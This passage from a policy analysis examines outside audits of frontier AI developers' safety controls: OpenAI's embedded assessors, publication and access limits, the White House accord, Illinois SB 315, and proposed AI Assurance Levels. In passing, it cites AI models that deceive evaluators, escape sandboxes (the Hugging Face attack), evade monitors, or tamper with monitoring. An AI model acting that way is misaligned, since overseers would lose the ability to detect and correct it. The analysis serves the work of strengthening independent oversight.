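| OpenAI: METR, first assessment | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run, including what tests and monitors missed | Mostly operation | — | Training | — |
| OpenAI: METR, second assessment | Monitors | Not yet agreed | Not yet agreed | Not yet agreed | — |
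| OpenAI: Transluce | Quality and coverage of alignment evaluations | Mostly design | Six weeks, then about eight in early 2027 | Training | Transluce, for its own report |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training runs | Mainly helps to build and run controls | — | Training | — |
| Anthropic: METR | — | — | — | — | — |
| Anthropic: SecureBio | One chapter of a risk report | Mostly design | — | — | — |

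The durations are how long the assessors work, not the period their conclusions cover. For example, Apollo could spend four months studying a model that employees used for only three weeks, and Transluce could spend six weeks on evaluations that OpenAI ran over the previous year.

Nobody listed in the last column combines findings from the different assessors. OpenAI describes the assessments as complementing its safety cases, so it may combine the results there, but then it would be writing the overall conclusion about itself. An outside lead assessor could instead check whether Apollo's claim about detectability is consistent with METR's findings about monitors, and whether both assessors used the same version of the monitoring system.

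The OpenAI assessments also leave large gaps. For the hypothetical developer with 20 controls, they would cover monitoring and pre-release testing most fully. None is mainly about the sandbox, the protection of model weights or the response to alarms. METR might come across a sandbox escape in its training run, but it would be looking for misaligned behaviour, not testing every route out of the sandbox. Four favourable reports would not show that OpenAI had corrected the containment failure behind the Hugging Face attack.

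### What the assessors may publish

Publication terms have improved since 2025, but OpenAI still controls much of the evidence the public can see. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's experiments on an open-weight model, it had to submit its post to the company for review and approval. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve its post on the June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

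In the summer pilot on monitoring, OpenAI received a 61-page internal report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. According to CNA, OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the two organisations couldn't independently disclose those redactions. They had not always accepted such a restriction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, came with a statement that the companies had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report noted.

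The November agreements let assessors explain more. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Each report will also list the questions Apollo couldn't assess.

Apollo has a stricter rule for what employees tell it. It can publish this information only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week in October, Apollo could publish this if the logs confirm the gap. If the logs are missing and OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusion, but not what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and mistakes, but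 it protects the public least when records are poor, which is when an employee's account matters most.

Transluce has editorial control over its report but can't publish results about internal-only models. If OpenAI's evaluations work well on a released model but miss deception in an unreleased one, the public report could include only the favourable result. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A body with authority over the company should therefore see both results, but the public won't be able to check what the committee does with them.

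One of OpenAI's September principles gives the company time to fix findings before an assessor publishes them. This delay is reasonable for a security flaw that an attacker could use the day after publication. But the report should still state when the flaw existed. Otherwise, readers could see that a control works without learning that it had failed for five months.

### Access and the September pledge

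OpenAI's assessors don't have the employee-level access that Altman promised, as Transluce states about its own pilot. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. The NPR report, carried by Boise State Public Radio as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), also says that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

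These limits affect the evidence. An employee who wants to report a problem may stay silent if the company has to join the conversation. When the company approves the interviewees, the assessor's sample of opinions is unrepresentative even if every interviewee is honest.

OpenAI replied to NPR that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak with people who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Based on these replies, the access may be more useful than earlier arrangements, but it still isn't equivalent to an employee's.

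Companies worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, Reuters reported in October, and the concern is reasonable. But a company can control what assessors take away without restricting what they see on site. In the summer pilot, the two researchers worked on OpenAI's own devices, which never left the premises, and staff accompanied them. OpenAI's November protocols, described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also include a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. Such protections weaken the argument for withholding safety-related messages.

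Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development, and that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Apollo's pilot meets the first part of this argument because it includes training and internal use, but it provides less access than Apollo had asked for. Apollo calls the pilot an ambitious first step, which is fair as long as the next steps follow.

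Mowshowitz also objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. A model could pass all of Apollo's tests while managers ignored a promised review before release. Transluce's follow-up may cover part of this by examining how evaluation results affect release decisions, but an auditor would need to compare each commitment with the decisions, dates and approvals it requires.

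Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently dismissed also criticised the programme. According to Mowshowitz, they had been closely involved with the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and they argue that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants hidden. OpenAI apparently dismissed them for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week at the company, despite Altman's public promise.

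Former employees in a dispute with a company aren't neutral witnesses, and their criticism doesn't show that OpenAI is hiding anything in particular. But Balesni is describing negotiations he saw, and his account is consistent with the published terms. Even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals, they could also make other employees reluctant to speak to assessors.

Six people may also be too few for such broad questions. Apollo's six have about 500 working days in total over four months, or around 125 for each claim, far more than the 18 person-days that the three outside investigators spent at OpenAI in the summer. But Apollo has to study training, tests and internal use, and each can produce more transcripts than six people could read. Like the summer investigators, Apollo will probably have to delegate some of the analysis to AI agents.

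A small team can still find serious faults, as two researchers did in the three-week monitoring pilot, but it will struggle to show that none remain.

### Who decides the next phase

A developer's control over the scope of the next phase can affect an assessor's independence even if the developer pays it nothing. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments or model evaluations, but developers give it access to their models and the computing credits (tokens) to run them. Access may matter more than a fee to an organisation that exists to study the most advanced models.

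OpenAI has a lot of control over that access. It approves the members of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant requests for more information. When the first phase was announced, OpenAI hadn't finalised the details of Transluce's 2027 assessment or agreed the scope of METR's second one. An assessor may reasonably wonder whether a harsh report in January will affect its chances of getting broader access in February, and this could influence the wording even if OpenAI makes no threat. The summer investigators acknowledged a similar pressure on their drafting.

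The developer can also influence what gets examined without changing any report. Suppose Transluce finds that one group of evaluations misses deception, and OpenAI then proposes that the next phase examine manipulation. The new topic might be worthwhile, but nobody outside the company would retest the evaluations that missed deception. After several phases, the assessors could have covered many topics without verifying that most of the problems they found were fixed.

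Mother Jones argued that an assessment isn't truly independent if OpenAI has the final say on much of what assessors investigate and can set different terms for each of them. It sometimes makes sense to give assessors different access, since Goodfire needs a model's internal data and Transluce needs evaluation results. Different publication rights are harder to justify because they make the assessors' reports difficult to compare and let a developer give more work to whichever organisation accepts the most restrictive terms.

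The existing agreements contain some protection. Transluce will publish what extra access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, and can also approach the committee directly. Disclosure gives OpenAI a stronger reason to approve requests, but OpenAI still decides whether to grant them.

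A stronger agreement would settle part of the next phase before the first one begins. Every serious deficiency could automatically lead to a retest by the same assessor, with the access needed to do it. The developer could propose other topics but couldn't remove the retest. If the two sides disagreed about access, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could decide and publish its reasons. The committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, not an outside body, but it has less reason than a product team to avoid an awkward question before a release.

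## What do laws, pledges and standards require?

Of the main AI laws and pledges, only Illinois's SB 315 legally requires regular outside audits of leading developers, starting in 2028. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 also calls for an outside assessment. California, New York and the EU mainly require developers to assess their own risks and publish or report the results.

| Instrument | Who checks the controls | Design or operation | How often | Criteria | Who receives the results |
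|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator | Operation, on the most natural reading | Not stated | Not stated | A committee of the company's board |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent third party | Mainly operation | Every year from 2028 | The developer's published safety framework | State officials, with a redacted summary for the public |
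| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | The developer | No outside audit required | No outside audit required | The developer's published safety framework | The public and state officials |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, with some outside testing of models | Both, but in the developer's own review | At least once a year | The developer's framework under the Code | The EU's AI Office |

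None of these laws, pledges or standards clearly requires a single outside conclusion that a developer's controls were both well designed and effective throughout a stated period. Under any of them, a developer can probably split the work among several assessors without naming anyone to combine the findings.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of controls and audits:

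1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team ensures that the controls are "operating as intended" and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

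The phrase "operating as intended" describes operating effectiveness better than design adequacy. Suppose the invented developer still intends high-risk commands to go ahead if no reviewer answers within 30 minutes. An auditor could watch 192 such commands go ahead without approval in a day and truthfully report that the timer operated as intended.

On a broader reading, a control that lets unauthorised actions through isn't operating as intended if the developer meant to stop them, even if the control follows its specification exactly. The accord doesn't specify which reading is right, so the auditor and the developer should choose one in their contract and state it in the report. The first layer calls for "robust" controls, but the third layer doesn't have the outside auditor judge whether they are robust.

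The accord also sets no audit period, so an assessment of a single week could satisfy it. Kumari's *US AI accord* reports that the accord specifies no single testing method and that the companies will meet regularly to establish standards. The National Law Review notes that the accord carries no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of supervision and doesn't require companies to publish audit reports. The accord also doesn't specify what the board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem.

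### An auditor hired before the standards exist

On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and set dates for some of these steps. CNA (2026) reported that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for their controls, and each "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

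By 31 December, the companies have to announce only "a roadmap and timeline" for technical controls that monitor their models' alignment, so the controls themselves may come later. This wording is from the White House statement, which the Russian state outlet Sputnik quotes at greater length in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

An auditor hired on 31 December could therefore spend a month at a company before it has any minimum standards. During that month, the auditor can still list the company's models and controls, draw threat paths, walk through real cases and save copies of settings and logs. The auditor can also test existing controls against the company's own specifications and report any design that would fail any reasonable standard.

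However, the auditor can't conclude that the company meets minimum standards the company hasn't written yet. Once the standards exist, the auditor could check December's records against them, but should make clear that staff weren't working to them in December.

A month also provides little evidence about controls that operate infrequently. If a daily control works on all 31 days of January, the upper 95% bound on its failure rate is still 9.2%. If a weekly control works all four times, the bound is about 53%. A control that is only planned provides no evidence of operation. When the board committee meets in January, it could hear a good account of which controls exist and where their design is weak, but is unlikely to hear reliable evidence that they work over time.

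One advantage of hiring the auditor early is that they can read the draft standards and warn that a phrase such as "adequate monitoring" is too vague to test. The company should still choose the figures itself, so that the auditor isn't later judging their own work, and it should do so before it sees any results.

The standards may differ between companies, since the White House statement calls them "internal". One company could require its monitor to catch 99% of planted attacks while another requires 80%, and both could receive favourable reports.

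The government's review will probably come too early to draw on a completed audit. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the Super Intelligence Force, a group of federal agencies that Trump announced on 4 October, will report on AI's risks and opportunities in 120 days. Its report is therefore due about 1 February.

### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026), the heaviest duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect unreleased model weights, respond to incidents and manage risks from their own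 use of models.

Many of the law's duties are to publish or report something, and complying with them doesn't show that a control works. The table, based on National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), separates these duties from the audit. All of them start on 1 January 2028.

| Type of duty | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Audit | Have an independent third party audit its compliance with its safety framework every year |
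| Publish | Publish the framework, review it every year and publish material updates within 30 days |
| Publish | Issue a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model |
| Report | Tell state officials about critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

A compliance audit mainly tests whether the developer did what it promised in its framework, so a developer could pass by keeping weak promises. The law limits this problem by listing topics the framework must cover. One is how the developer reviews whether its mitigations are adequate before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company. An auditor can check that this review took place and what evidence it used. It's less clear whether the auditor must also judge whether the developer's conclusion was right.

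The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the audit further. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a single incident must cause death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as helping to create a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. A control that only prevents agents from leaking customers' files might therefore fall outside the audit.

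The first audits may cover only a short period of operation. The duty to follow the framework starts on the same day as the audit duty, so developers won't complete a full year of required compliance until the end of 2028. An auditor who reports in March 2028 could examine the design of every control but would have less than three months of evidence about how the controls operated under the law. Records from 2027 could help if the developer already followed a similar framework in California.

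Accounts of the law differ on who sees the full audit report. The National Law Review says it goes to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, while the public gets a redacted summary. Hunton says all three get summarised and redacted reports. In a phased audit, officials who see only summaries may not be able to tell that a finding about monitoring undermines an earlier one about containment.

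A developer that breaks the law could pay up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

### California and New York

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois, California and New York laws as sharing one template, with similar definitions and thresholds. But Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires an annual independent audit.

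SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its mitigations. For example, a developer might write that it invites outsiders to test some of its models before release, and no auditor would have to confirm that the tests were thorough.

In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) explains the reasoning behind California's approach. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies have powers to verify their claims. Verification is the weak point, because a published framework doesn't show officials whether the company keeps its commitments. Ziosi accepts that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

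A published framework still gives an auditor dated, written criteria, and makes it harder for a developer to quietly change a promise after failing to keep it. A developer that has followed a framework in California since 2026 should also have better records for its first Illinois audit than one that starts in 2028.

Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, concern certifiers and auditors. SB 813, in its early form, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and would have given some legal protection to developers that chose certification. AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits required by state law, and would give people a way to report misconduct by auditors. It wouldn't itself require any audits, but it could help an audit requirement in another law work.

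### The EU's Code of Practice

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU AI Act with the California and New York laws because all of them generally require developers to assess and disclose how they manage risk. The EU Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Developers can sign the Code of Practice to help show that they comply.

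The Code comes closest to separating design from operation. At least once a year, each signatory must review whether its safety framework is adequate for the risks and whether it has followed that framework. In audit terms, the first question is about design adequacy and the second is about operating effectiveness. However, the company answers both questions itself and sends the result to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

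The Code also calls for independent outsiders to evaluate models. A developer may not need them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. These evaluations are not audits of the company's controls.

The AI Office receives the developer's framework review, its reports on individual models and its reports of serious incidents. It could therefore notice if a developer called its monitoring adequate in March and then, in May, reported a sandbox escape that had gone undetected. But it would only be comparing the developer's own documents unless it used its powers to request more information or carry out its own evaluation.

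### AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can satisfy the same rule but justify very different amounts of confidence. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in January 2026 so that readers could tell such audits apart. Each level gives auditors more access, in addition to what they have at the level below.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
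| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety classifiers on or off, and a few internal documents | Differences between documents and actual practice; undisclosed systems |
| 2. Moderate | At least several months | Some of the systems' inner workings, samples of logs, decision records, past incidents and interviews across teams | Problems outside the sample; sustained concealment |
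| 3. High | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine any process or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering, short-notice inspections of buildings, checks on hardware and several independent audit teams | Completely new ways of evading the checks |

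The invented developer's action monitor shows what each level adds. At level 1, the auditor could read the monitor's specification and test one system, but would have to trust the developer about the rest. At level 2, the auditor could repeat some of the developer's tests, sample the logs and ask reviewers how they make decisions. At level 3, the auditor could use a live feed to check for years whether the monitor was running on every known agent. At level 4, the auditor could also check the computing hardware for agents the developer had hidden.

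Higher levels also reduce the risk of what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, such as judging a whole company by its well-controlled public product without examining a riskier system elsewhere in the company.

At level 2, auditors check that the model they tested is the one the developer has deployed, so the developer can't easily have them test a safer version. But audits at levels 1 and 2 are much better at finding mistakes than fraud. Auditors at these levels should tell readers which of the developer's statements their conclusion depends on.

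Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January, they thought level 2 could be ready by mid-2026. Level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. The accord doesn't specify a level, so a three-week review at level 1 and a six-month audit at level 2 could both satisfy it.

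Companies have a reason to choose the shorter audit because it costs less. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. A developer at Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold could afford a $1 million audit, which would cost 0.2% of its revenue. But the maximum fine for a first violation is also $1 million, so a reluctant developer may not pay for a thorough audit just to avoid the fine.

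The levels measure the depth of an audit, so a report still needs to state the period covered and the criteria used, for example "Level 2, January to June, against the published framework of 1 January".

### Who is qualified to be the auditor?

Desai criticises the accord for not specifying who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment through assessments of very different quality. In one of her examples, the firm that assesses a company's controls also helped design them. In another, customers mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for approval of the whole system.

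Desai heads the audit firm Schellman and would probably benefit from rules that favour accredited firms. That is a reason to be careful about her proposed remedies, which include minimum qualifications, accreditation where appropriate and independent reviews of assessors' work. This interest doesn't undermine her criticism of the text, because the National Law Review lists the same omissions, which it calls understandable in a short voluntary agreement but also the agreement's main weakness.

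Illinois goes further than the accord. EIN Presswire reports that SB 315 includes standards to help ensure that auditors have the right expertise and no financial conflicts of interest. Finding people who meet those standards may be the harder problem. The column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) argues that the law requires an audit by a profession that doesn't exist.

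People already do parts of the job. Desai explains that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers might use them, while assurance professionals know how to assess governance, controls and evidence. Neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess a whole AI system. An accountant might confirm that a monitor's test results are complete without noticing that the tests are too easy. A machine-learning researcher might design excellent tests but accept the developer's list of models without checking it. A lead auditor can combine both kinds of expertise in one team, but Illinois developers have only until 2028 to find enough such teams.

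Brundage and colleagues propose rules for auditors that get stricter at each level. Level 1 requires auditors to disclose conflicts of interest. Level 2 adds accreditation, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and limits on how much an auditor can depend on one client. Level 3 requires someone other than the developer to pay for the audit. They also propose an oversight body, modelled on the PCAOB, that could revoke auditors' accreditation. Some of Brundage's co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they too have an interest in how such rules treat different kinds of assessor.

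Strict entry rules could make the shortage of auditors worse. Rules that only large accounting firms could meet in 2027 would exclude small research groups like those that found the faults in OpenAI's monitors. A temporary rule could let such groups examine the controls they understand, under a lead auditor who meets the full requirements. It should not relax the ban on auditors assessing controls they helped to build, because they would still be judging their own work.
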